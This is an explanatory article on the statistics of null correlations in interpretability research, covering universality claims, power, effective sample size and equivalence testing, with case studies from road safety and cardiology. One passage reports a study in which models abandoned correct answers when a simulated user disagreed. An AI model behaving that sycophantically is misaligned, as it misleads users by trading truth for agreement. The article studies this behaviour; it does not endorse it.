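# Null correlations as evidence of universality in interpretability research: non-rejection, independence and equivalence testing

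## Universality claims and the argument from a null correlation

Universality is the claim that different neural networks learn the same features or mechanisms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these automatically until the network does well on examples, but even the network's makers don't fully understand how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Its researchers look inside trained networks for features and circuits. Features are patterns of internal activity that represent some property of the input, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Circuits are sets of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation.

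In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed, as one of three speculative claims, that analogous features and circuits form in many different models. They called this universality. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested a narrow version of the claim in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They compared the activity of neurons, the network's working units, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted a neuron as universal if it had a close counterpart in the other copies. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this criterion.

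### Weak and strong universality

A low count of matching neurons does not settle whether universality holds, because two networks can be alike in some respects and differ in others. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes two forms of the claim. Weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if each encodes them in its own way. Strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge towards a shared form. Two networks that sort a list by the same procedure, but represent the half-sorted list with quite different patterns of activity, would support the weak form and count against the strong one. An older review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), defines the two forms differently. Its weak form allows specific circuits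 to vary between models as long as the solutions follow common principles, and its strong form requires the same core features and circuits in every model.

Barez and colleagues consider the weak form supported because researchers keep finding the same features and circuits in models of different kinds and sizes. They consider the strong form less well supported. The evidence for it is usually a similarity score, which measures how closely the internal representations of two or more models match, and recent studies have found such results fragile.

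In representational similarity analysis, a researcher gives two models the same sentences, measures the distance between the internal representations of every pair of sentences in each model, and correlates the two lists of distances. A high score means that sentences close together in one model tend to be close together in the other. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, drew on a pool of 16 language models and found that their representations were much more similar in broad layout than in fine distinctions. On web text, the average score was about 0.53 when every pair of sentences counted and about 0.10 when only the very nearest neighbours counted.

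Circuits can also be the "same" in other senses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five: two circuits may match in what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other parts, or which region of parameter space they occupy. Trott then tracked a simple component that directs attention to the immediately preceding token through the training of language models of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each size. It consistently emerged around the thousandth training step, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Its position in the network varied much more. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, similarly criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question when the answer can differ for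 each of its parts.

### What depends on the answer

If universality holds, a discovery made in one network applies to many others. Gurnee and colleagues describe the hope, which goes back to Olah and colleagues, of a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult whenever a new model came out. They add that if every model has its own circuits, slow manual study of any one model makes less sense, and the effort would be better spent on automated methods. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that if only weak universality is true, even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise to others.

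The same question has practical importance for safety tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another review, describes the prospect of developing alignment techniques on small, easily studied models and applying them to the most advanced ones, but notes that many known circuits are specific to one model or task. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, argues that a geometry shared across models would give such transfer a defensible basis, and that if models share no such geometry, researchers need to know before they attempt it.

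Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried transferring interpretability tools from one model to another. One of these tools was a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that makes a chatbot decline requests when added to its internal state. They took 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models in each pair. They used the resulting activity to fit a linear map that translates the first model's internal states into the second's. They then translated the first model's refusal direction with this map, added the result to the second model's internal state, and compared the effect with that of the second model's own refusal direction.

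The imported direction achieved 54% of the native effect when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, and 102% after the researchers added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data. Random directions achieved 1% at most, so the effect was specific to the tool. With a map fitted only on school mathematics problems, the imported direction achieved just 2%. A second tool, which scores candidate answers for correctness, gave similar results. It kept between 16% and 77% of its benefit, depending on the test, with a map fitted on ordinary questions, and between 88% and 98% once the map's data included prompts of the kind the tool reads. This is good evidence that some mechanisms correspond across models, and that the correspondence shows up only where the map has data.

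### Correlation and significance

To learn how widely a similarity between models holds, researchers often test whether it varies with a model attribute, a property on which models differ, such as parameter count, accuracy, architecture or training data. The effect of size is disputed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that similarity between models grows with their size and performance. Wu and Khosla cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected the similarity scores for the effects of network width and choice of layer. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared for overall similarity but persisted for local neighbourhoods.

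Checks of this kind rely on a few statistical ideas, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a researcher has eight language models, each twice the size of the one before, and has scored how closely each matches a fixed reference model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Doublings above the smallest | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.66 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.55 |
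| D | 8 | 3 | 0.63 |
| E | 16 | 4 | 0.69 |
| F | 32 | 5 | 0.57 |
| G | 64 | 6 | 0.68 |
| H | 128 | 7 | 0.64 |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (both rise together). To compute it, the researcher takes each model's distance from the average size and from the average score, multiplies the two, adds up the products, and divides by a term that removes the units:

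r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is model size in doublings, with a mean of 3.5, and y is the similarity score, with a mean of 0.625. The products of each model's deviations from the two means sum to 0.32. The squared deviations sum to 42 for size and 0.0194 for the score, so r is 0.32 / √(42 × 0.0194), or about 0.35. In these eight models, the larger ones tend to score somewhat higher.

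Eight models are only a sample, and the researcher wants to know about models in general. Statisticians write ρ for the population correlation, the value r would take if one could measure every model of the kind in question. (Interpretability papers often use ρ for Spearman's rank correlation instead, which is r computed on the ranks of the sample values.) It remains unclear what the population is for language models, and Trott points out that the field has no settled idea of what a representative sample would look like.

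A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that ρ = 0. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of drawing a sample whose r is at least as far from zero as the one observed. For a correlation in n models, the test usually uses t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), which has a known distribution under the null hypothesis as long as the models are independent draws and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The example gives t = 0.93 and p = 0.39. If size and similarity were unrelated, about 39 in every 100 samples of eight models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction.

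By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With eight models, this requires r to be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. Otherwise, the result is a non-rejection, and the observed correlation is a null correlation, meaning one that is not significantly different from zero. The true correlation ρ may or may not be zero.

A confidence interval gives a range for ρ rather than a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The standard procedure for correlations converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is 0.37 here, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), and converts the two results back to correlations. For the eight models, the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.85.

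A test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is a false alarm: ρ is zero and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis anyway. The threshold of 0.05 limits such errors to 5% of the cases in which the null hypothesis is true. A type II error is a miss, in which ρ differs from zero and the researcher fails to reject. The threshold alone does not fix how often that happens, since the rate also depends on the size of the true correlation and the number of models. (Equivalence tests turn the arrangement round and make the presence of a sizeable correlation the hypothesis to reject.)

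### The argument in five steps

The argument from a null correlation leads from a test of this kind to a claim of universality. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A universal property should not depend on model attributes.
2. The observed correlation between the property and an attribute is not significant.
3. So the true correlation is zero.
4. So the property is independent of the attribute.
5. So the property is universal.

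The first premise is well motivated. Gurnee and colleagues insist that universality must be measured over some dimension of variation, meaning a change in the model, its data or its training. Calling a feature universal means little without saying how the models compared differed. They varied only the random initialisation, which they took to be the smallest change available; a stronger claim would need variation in size, architecture or data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also argues that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what all of those systems have in common. Networks differ in parameter count, so a property that appeared only at some parameter counts would be a property of large or small networks rather than of networks in general.

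Only the second premise reports data, which in the invented example is the finding that r = 0.35 with p = 0.39. In the third step, the researcher moves from the sample to the population and infers that ρ = 0, although the sample correlation was 0.35. The fourth step moves from zero correlation to independence, which is a stronger claim. Two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, so knowing a model's size would not help anyone guess its similarity score. In the fifth step, the researcher returns to the first and concludes that the property is universal because it behaves as a universal property should.

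### Two uses of the argument

Researchers use null correlations in two ways, sometimes side by side. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does both for 162 vision models. In the invariance use, researchers treat the null itself as a sign of universality. The researcher with the eight models would report that similarity shows no significant correlation with size, say that similarity therefore holds regardless of scale, and offer this as a reason to believe that the representations are universal. This argument involves all five steps.

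In the ruling-out use, the researcher has already shown a similarity by other means, but it might be a by-product of some less interesting factor. The researcher measures that factor, finds no significant correlation, and sets that explanation aside.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) uses the same form of argument to compare many languages within one network, whereas most universality research compares many networks. Mathewson fed words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages to a translation model built by Meta to test whether it represents a concept the same way in every language. For direct evidence, Mathewson subtracted each language's average offset and compared the distances between representations. For words presented on their own, different concepts were 2.46 times as far apart as the same concept in different languages. The ratio in shuffled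 data was 1.01.

The languages might converge only because words for the same thing often look or sound alike across languages and the model picked up on the resemblance. Mathewson tested this across 92 languages written in the Latin alphabet by checking whether the concepts with the most similar words were also the ones on which the languages converged most. Similarity of spelling accounted for 1.2% of the variation in convergence (p = 0.272), and similarity of sound accounted for almost none of it (p = 0.929).

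This second use requires less of the null correlation. The case for shared concepts already rests on the distances, so Mathewson does not need step 5. Spelling can have some influence, as long as it is too small to account for the pattern. In the invariance use, the null correlation is itself the evidence for universality, and the conclusion depends on all of steps 2 through 5.

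## What a non-significant correlation does and does not show

The third step of the argument goes from "not significant" to "zero". A p-value cannot support this step, because its calculation assumes that ρ = 0. A large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if that assumption, and every other assumption of the test, were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the same data would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses, and that any hypothesis with a larger p-value fits the data better.

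In the example of the eight invented models, r = 0.35 and p = 0.39 for the null hypothesis that ρ = 0. The researcher could have tested any other value of ρ in the same way. The value that fits the data best is 0.35 (p = 1). A true correlation of about 0.63 fits as well as zero does, and every value between the two fits better. If the researcher had tested ρ = 0.5 instead, the test would not have rejected that either (p = 0.69), and by the same reasoning the researcher would have concluded that the true correlation is 0.5.

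Researchers often misread a non-significant result as "there is no effect". *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a critique of significance thresholds, cites surveys of five journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology, in which 38% to 63% of the sampled articles made this mistake. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, notes that such a result can mean that there is no effect, that the study was too weak to detect a real one, or that the data are ambiguous. The p-value alone doesn't distinguish between these, so the researcher also needs to know how likely the test was to detect a real correlation.

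### Power and the number of models

Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Calculating it requires knowing how much r varies from sample to sample. For reasonably large n, the standard deviation of r is about (1 − ρ²)/√n, which depends on the unknown ρ. The distribution of r is also skewed when ρ is far from zero.

The statistician Ronald Fisher solved both problems by transforming r. Applying a function g to r multiplies small deviations from ρ by about g′(ρ), the slope of g at ρ, so the standard deviation of g(r) is about g′(ρ)(1 − ρ²)/√n. This doesn't depend on ρ if g′(ρ) = 1/(1 − ρ²), and integrating that slope gives z = atanh(r), the logarithmic formula used earlier for the confidence interval. Replacing n with n − 3 gives a closer approximation, so z is roughly normally distributed around atanh(ρ) with a standard error of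 1/√(n − 3).

The test rejects ρ = 0 when z lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true correlation is ρ, then z is centred δ = √(n − 3) · atanh(ρ) standard errors away from zero, and

power ≈ Φ(δ − 1.96) + Φ(−δ − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is usually tiny. For 80% power, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so the number of models required is n ≈ 3 + (2.80/atanh ρ)².

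| True correlation ρ | atanh(ρ) | Models needed for 80% power | Power with 12 models | Power with 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 783 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.203 | 194 | 9% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.310 | 85 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 29 | 38% | 16% |

With twelve models, a researcher will miss a true correlation of 0.5 more often than not. With six, the chance of detecting it is 16%, not far above the 5% chance of a significant result when ρ is zero.

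Some recent studies of many models report such calculations. *STAMP* (2026), which tries to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar data, simulated its test and found about 68% power to detect a rank correlation of 0.5 with 27 models. The formula gives 77% for an ordinary correlation, but tests on ranks are usually a little weaker. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) has 79 models, enough by the formula to detect a correlation of about 0.31 with 80% power. It reports its design sensitivity, meaning the correlations a study of its size could detect, and acknowledges that it can't reliably detect small associations.

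To judge a null correlation, a researcher has to decide how large a correlation would matter and calculate the study's power to detect one of that size. "Achieved power" instead treats the observed correlation as the true one, so it only restates the p-value. A result exactly at the 0.05 threshold has an achieved power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less, however large the study.

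### The Neyman-Pearson reply

Defenders of significance tests can justify drawing a conclusion from a non-rejection by appealing to the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which treats a test as a rule for choosing between two hypotheses. The researcher fixes the rates of false alarms and misses in advance, collects a sample large enough to meet both, and then follows the rule. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, explain that rejecting the null hypothesis in this framework means deciding to act as though the alternative were true. By the same logic, a researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis acts as though it were true, which is reasonable because the rate of misses is low. With 139 models and the usual significance threshold, the test has 95% power at ρ = 0.3. A researcher who treats every non-rejection from such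 a test as a zero correlation will overlook at most one in twenty of the correlations that are 0.3 or stronger.

*Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example of a test that comes close to this standard. It compares pain scores in two randomly assigned groups, with a significance threshold of 0.01 and 90% power to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A non-significant result should occur 99% of the time if there is no difference and 10% of the time if the difference is 0.30, so it is about ten times as likely if there is no difference. With a correlation across twelve models, a non-significant result should occur 95% of the time if the true correlation is zero and 62% of the time if it is 0.5. That result is only about one and a half times as likely if the true correlation is zero, so it is weak evidence for zero over 0.5.

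Statisticians disagree about what it means to act as though the null were true. Schubert and colleagues stress that the theory offers a rule of behaviour whose error rates hold over many repetitions, and that it does not treat the outcome of a single study as evidence. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, think this reading is too narrow. They argue that in scientific work "accept" and "reject" are shorthand for claims about evidence, and that data support a claim only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. On their view, a non-rejection with 95% power at ρ = 0.3 is evidence that the correlation is weaker than 0.3. On either view, a non-rejection from six models carries very little weight. Neither view lets the researcher conclude that ρ is exactly 0, since no realistic study has high power against every small correlation. Detecting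 ρ = 0.001 with 80% power would take almost eight million models.

The reply also depends on how the researcher arrived at the result. Before seeing the data, the researcher must have chosen an alternative that matters for the question. The assumptions behind the power calculation, including the independence of the observations, must hold, and the researcher must not have picked the most convenient of several tests. Greenland and colleagues note that a p-value can be large because someone selected it for being large, although people usually worry about selection for small ones. A researcher who wants to show that similarity does not depend on size has a reason to prefer large p-values, and often has several similarity scores and several measures of size to choose from.

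*T-FIX* (2025) makes the Neyman-Pearson case explicitly. The benchmark scores expert alignment, meaning how far a language model's written explanations draw on the features experts consider relevant. The correlations between this score and the accuracy of the model's answers, each based on 100 examples, were mostly non-significant. In an appendix, *T-FIX* uses the formula above to calculate that power exceeds 95% for ρ of 0.35 or more. It concludes that the benchmark could detect any practically meaningful correlation and that expert alignment and accuracy are "largely independent dimensions".

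The calculation is sound, but the conclusion requires that correlations below 0.35 have no practical meaning, and *T-FIX* gives no reason to think so. At ρ = 0.2 the power is 52%, about the same as a coin toss, and at 0.1 it is 17%. The strongest part of the evidence is that the pattern recurred over seven tasks and four ways of prompting. If the true correlation were 0.2 everywhere, about half of those 28 tests should have come out significant. A correlation of 0.1 is harder to exclude, since it would produce only about five significant results, against one or two by chance. (Equivalence tests deal with this more directly.)

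### Two correlations from 2026

Jeong's study of shared emotion geometry examined twelve small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Six were base models, and the other six were their instruct versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions. For each model, Jeong derived patterns of activity for 21 emotions and found the layer where these patterns were most distinct from one another. This layer was between 35% and 58% of the way through the network, and its position had a rank correlation of −0.48 with model size (p = 0.11).

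Jeong calls this correlation weak and concludes that the position of the best layer is better understood as a signature of the model family than as a function of scale. The confidence interval is too wide to justify calling the correlation weak. On Fisher's scale, −0.48 becomes −0.523, and with twelve models the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The 95% limits are −1.176 and 0.130, which convert back to correlations of about −0.83 and 0.13. This method is approximate for rank correlations, and the interval is if anything slightly too narrow. The data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong tendency for larger models to have their best layer earlier.

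Jeong also bases the conclusion on the clustering of best-layer positions by family: about 54% for the two Qwen models, 41% for the two Mistral models, and 38% or 39% for the four Llama models. But each family in the sample comes in a single size, except Llama, which comes in two, so a family signature would look much the same as an effect of size.

The result also depends on one model. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model, has its best layer at 35% of depth, while its instruct version has it at 58%. Jeong excludes the base version from the claim of shared geometry because its internal states all point in nearly the same direction, which makes comparisons unreliable. Numerical errors left no usable values beyond about the twelfth of its 26 layers, so its best layer could only come from the lower half. Without this model, Jeong's published figures give a correlation of −0.89.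 Dropping a model after seeing the result is a questionable way to establish an effect of model size, but a null correlation is poor evidence of no effect if removing one doubtful observation makes it strong.

The other example has half as many models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, then a simulated user disagreed and asked them to reconsider. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, perhaps because it had initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine and had little room to move further in that direction. If this ceiling effect were general, models that initially said "genuine" more often should abandon correct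 answers less often. The correlation between these two rates was r = −0.16, with p = 0.77.

In an appendix on power, Jittham calls this result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect", and gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.70 (Fisher's method gives −0.86 to 0.75). It also notes that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models. This is the right way to report such a number. Jittham is less careful in another appendix, where it describes the coefficient as near zero and uses it to claim that initial credulity "does not straightforwardly predict" giving way under pressure.

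Jittham also remarks that GPT-4.1 largely drives the relationship. The published figures support this, since the correlation among the other five models is +0.54. The paper recommends that future work include at least 15 to 20 models, but that is still too few, because the power to detect a correlation of 0.5 would then be only 48% to 62%.

### Related models are not independent observations

All of these calculations assume that each model is an independent draw from some population, which is seldom true of language models. An instruct model starts from the parameters of its base model and often changes little. Models in the same family share an architecture, a training procedure and much of their data, and even models from rival companies train on overlapping web text. Jeong mentions this overlap as one possible reason why the emotion geometry looks so similar across families. If two models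 are nearly copies of each other, the second adds little information about models in general.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. Suppose that n models fall into clusters of m models each. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is 1 if they have identical values, and 0 if they are no more alike than models from different clusters. When m observations with variance σ² are correlated in this way, their average has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ICC]/m, where independent observations would give σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the amount by which the cluster exaggerates its own information, so

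effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ICC]

The formula is exact for an average. It also works as an approximation for a correlation when the attribute, here model size, is the same for every member of a cluster.

Jeong's data has twelve models (n = 12) in pairs (m = 2). If the base and instruct versions in each pair always had the same best layer, the ICC would be 1 and the twelve models would count as six. The mean squares between pairs (82.8) and within pairs (50.4) give an estimate of the actual ICC. For clusters of two, the ICC is the difference between the mean squares divided by their sum, or (82.8 − 50.4)/(82.8 + 50.4) = 0.24. The effective sample size is therefore 12/1.24, or about 9.7, and the confidence interval for the correlation widens to between −0.86 and 0.23.

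Six pairs are too few to estimate an ICC precisely, and this estimate is low almost entirely because the two Gemma models differ so much. Without that pair the ICC is 0.87, so the other ten models carry about as much information as 5.3 independent ones. If the twelve models count as six, the interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54. The simplest remedy is to average each pair and treat the six averages as the data. This gives a rank correlation of −0.77 (p = 0.10), which is much stronger than −0.48 but still not significant.

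Relatedness makes p-values too small, so some significant correlations are false positives. A non-significant correlation usually stays non-significant after correcting for relatedness, but its confidence interval widens, so it rules out fewer possible values of the true correlation than it seemed to.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study took a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language, and tested whether adding it while the model read another language strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences. The 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs. When Rahbar treated the pairs as independent, the strengthening effect appeared to fall with the distance between the languages (p = 0.0006). But each language appears in 32 pairs, so Rahbar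 also shuffled the language labels, which keeps each language's pairs together, and obtained p = 0.155.

This turned a significant result into a null one. An intervention that did nothing would also show no trend with distance, so Rahbar first checked that the intervention worked. Directions from all seventeen languages beat random directions of the same size when applied to other languages. Rahbar still claims only to have found no evidence of a trend with distance.

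The same problem arises whenever researchers score pairs of models. Thirty models make 435 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in 29 of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole models. It also uses PhyloLM, which infers from models' outputs how closely they are related. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, and calculates a genetic distance between models. These distances could help researchers define clusters when companies do not disclose how they built their models.

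Another option is to compare models only with others in the same family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested whether four measures of how far a model shares representations across languages predict how well it transfers skills between them. The analysis used 21 base models from five families and left out instruction-tuned variants, because differences in later training would have confounded the comparison. One permutation test shuffled the transfer scores across all the models, and a second shuffled them only within each family. The second test controls for any correlation that arises only because some families score higher than others on both sharing and transfer.

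One measure, based on whether a word's nearest neighbours in the representation include words from other languages, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer and passed both tests. Another measure's association with transfer depended on differences between model families. A third, a standard similarity score called CKA, showed no association at any level. This may be because CKA varied only between 0.58 and 0.73 across all 21 models, and a score that varies so little is hard to correlate with anything. Testing within families also reduces power. One of the five families has only one model, so there is nothing to shuffle within it.

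### Comparing two correlations

A related error is to conclude that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.60 is significant (p = 0.04) and one of 0.55 is not (p = 0.06), although the difference between them is small. Claiming a difference requires testing the difference itself. For correlations from two separate samples, this means dividing the difference between their z-values by its standard error, √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]. When both correlations come from the same sample and share a variable, their sampling errors are correlated. The usual choice is then Williams' test, which accounts for the correlation between the two unshared variables.

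*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares the step-by-step explanations that language models write when they answer the same question in different languages. Bilingual annotators judged whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 English-Spanish pairs of explanations and 60 English-Chinese pairs. Sun and colleagues then compared these judgements with two automatic scores, a stepwise score that matches the explanations step by step and a holistic score that compares them as wholes. For the Spanish pairs, the stepwise score correlated with the judgements at 0.44 (p < 0.001) and the holistic score at 0.03 (p = 0.80).

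Sun and colleagues then used Williams' test to compare the correlations. The difference was 0.41 (p = 0.007), and for Chinese it was 0.44 (also p = 0.007). They present these small studies, which cover a single model's explanations, as corroboration of their automated results.

They also report that the stepwise score's correlation with human judgement did not differ between the two language pairs (p = 0.65). On Fisher's scale, the difference is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.19. The 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.45, so the correlations for the two language pairs could still differ considerably.

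Jeong's paper compares a significant correlation with a non-significant one without testing the difference between them. Model size has a significant rank correlation of −0.89 with how much the distances between emotions vary within a model, and a non-significant one of −0.48 with the position of the best layer. Jeong infers that scale changes how sharply a model separates emotions but not where in the network it does so. Williams' test of the difference, applied to the published figures, gives p = 0.056, even if all twelve models are treated as independent. Without the Gemma base model, the correlation with position is the stronger of the two, at −0.89 compared with −0.86.

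## Cases in other sciences where "no significant effect" was read as "no effect"

Researchers in several fields have read non-significant results as showing no effect, and in some of those fields later data showed effects that the first studies had missed. One example concerns a traffic rule now familiar to most American drivers.

### Right turns at red lights

In 1975, Virginia allowed drivers to turn right at a red light only where a sign permitted it. Its legislature wanted to know whether to adopt the rule used in 27 states, which lets drivers turn after stopping unless a sign forbids it. In *Right Turn on Red*, Parker, Jordan and colleagues (1975) compared crashes at 20 Virginia intersections in the year before and the year after signs allowing the turn went up. Because traffic had grown, they measured crashes per million trips through each intersection. They found no significant difference,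 overall or for any type of crash, and concluded that allowing the turn had not increased crashes.

The published counts show that this test could rule out little. The intervals below treat crashes as independent and adjust for traffic growth of about 5%.

| Type of crash | Before | After | Change per trip | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 308 | 337 | +4% | −11% to +21% |
| Injury crashes | 43 | 60 | +33% | −10% to +96% |
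| Property damage only | 265 | 277 | −1% | −16% to +17% |

The data were compatible with anything from a small fall in injury crashes to a near doubling. If the turns had raised injury crashes by 20%, the study would have had about a 14% chance of detecting it. Yet the two state agencies behind the study told the governor and legislature that they could "discern no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians". A reader without statistical training would take that to mean the rule was safe.

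Parker and colleagues also counted traffic conflicts, in which a driver has to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Conflicts fell from 171 to 148 after the signs went up, which was not significant either. The researchers took this as a sign that turning on red might make intersections safer, although they had dismissed the rise in crashes because it was not significant. They warned that engineers had put the signs at relatively safe intersections and that the results applied only to similar ones, but then recommended a rule that they expected to raise the share of approaches allowing the turn from 8.6% to about 80%.

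They also took reassurance from seven earlier studies. Only one met both of their methodological requirements, but they argued that the agreement among the studies made them more valuable as a group. Studies can also agree because they are all too small to detect an effect. If seven independent studies each had 14% power, all seven would miss a real effect about a third of the time. The earlier estimates were mixed. In Indiana, injury crashes rose while total crashes fell, and in Oklahoma the overall crash rate fell by 4.7%. Combining such estimates gives more information than counting how many were non-significant.

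Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher, used the Virginia study as an example in a 2004 paper on the harm done by significance tests. He objected to testing each study's data separately, as if no earlier knowledge existed. He compared this habit to "trying to sink a battleship by firing lead shot at it", as quoted in *The harm done by tests of significance* (2015), a blog post about the paper.

A much larger study later found the effect. In *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents*, Preusser, Leaf and colleagues (1981) analysed more than 120,000 pedestrian crashes and 64,000 bicycle crashes from three states and two cities. After the permissive rule took effect, crashes in which a vehicle turning right at a signal hit a pedestrian rose by 43% to 107%, depending on the place. Those in which it hit a cyclist rose by 72% to 123%. The increases began when the law changed,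 on three different dates, and crashes involving other manoeuvres at signals did not rise comparably. Typically, the driver was looking left for a gap in traffic and hit someone coming from the right.

Even so, crashes involving a turn on red made up only 1% to 3% of all pedestrian and bicycle crashes, and few were fatal. Preusser and colleagues also describe a survey of fourteen jurisdictions that found no overall increase in crashes at signals but 37% more crashes involving right-turning vehicles. Counting all crashes together had obscured the large increase in right-turn crashes. An average similarity score can hide a dependence on model size in the same way if size affects only a few features.

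The non-significant results were only one reason the rule spread. Preusser and colleagues attribute its adoption mainly to savings in time and fuel. A 1975 federal energy law also made allowing the turn a condition for certain funds, according to Streetsblog USA's *It’s Time for Cities to Rethink Right Turns on Red* (2018). But the safety studies helped remove the main objection. In *Right-turn-on-red*, a national study, the consultancy Alan M. Voorhees and Associates supported the rule for every state and promised savings "without sacrificing safety". Virginia adopted the rule from 1 January 1977, according to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red Legislation* (1978).

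*Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* (Harshman, 2004) proposed that researchers should have to support a claim of "no difference" at p < 0.05, just as they must support a claim of a difference. Equivalence tests work this way. By that standard, the Virginia data would have supported only the claim that injury crashes had risen by less than about 84%.

### Anti-inflammatory drugs and heart rhythm

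In cardiology, a significance threshold made two matching results look contradictory. Both concerned whether non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, raise the risk of atrial fibrillation, a common disturbance of heart rhythm. *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and risk of atrial fibrillation or flutter* (Schmidt, Christiansen and colleagues, 2011) compared nearly 33,000 newly diagnosed patients in Denmark with 326,000 people of the same age and sex, according to NEJM Clinician. After adjustment for other risk factors, the rate of atrial fibrillation was about 1.2 times as high among people currently taking ordinary NSAIDs, and 1.3 times as high among those taking COX-2 inhibitors, a newer, more selective type.

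Two members of the Danish team, Schmidt and Rothman, later criticised other researchers' reading of a non-significant result in a 2014 letter, *Mistaken inference caused by reliance on and misinterpretation of a significance test*. Those researchers had found a risk ratio of 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.48 (p = 0.091). They concluded that the drugs were "not associated" with atrial fibrillation because the interval included 1, which means no difference in risk. They also said that their result contrasted with an earlier study, which had found the same risk ratio of 1.2, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.33 (p = 0.0003). The letter became widely known when Amrhein, Greenland and McShane used the example in a 2019 comment in *Nature*.

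Both studies estimated a risk ratio of 1.2, but with different precision. Dividing one risk ratio by the other gives 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 1.26. Pooling the studies in proportion to their precision leaves the estimate at 1.2 and narrows the interval to between 1.10 and 1.31, so the supposedly conflicting study slightly strengthened the evidence for an association.

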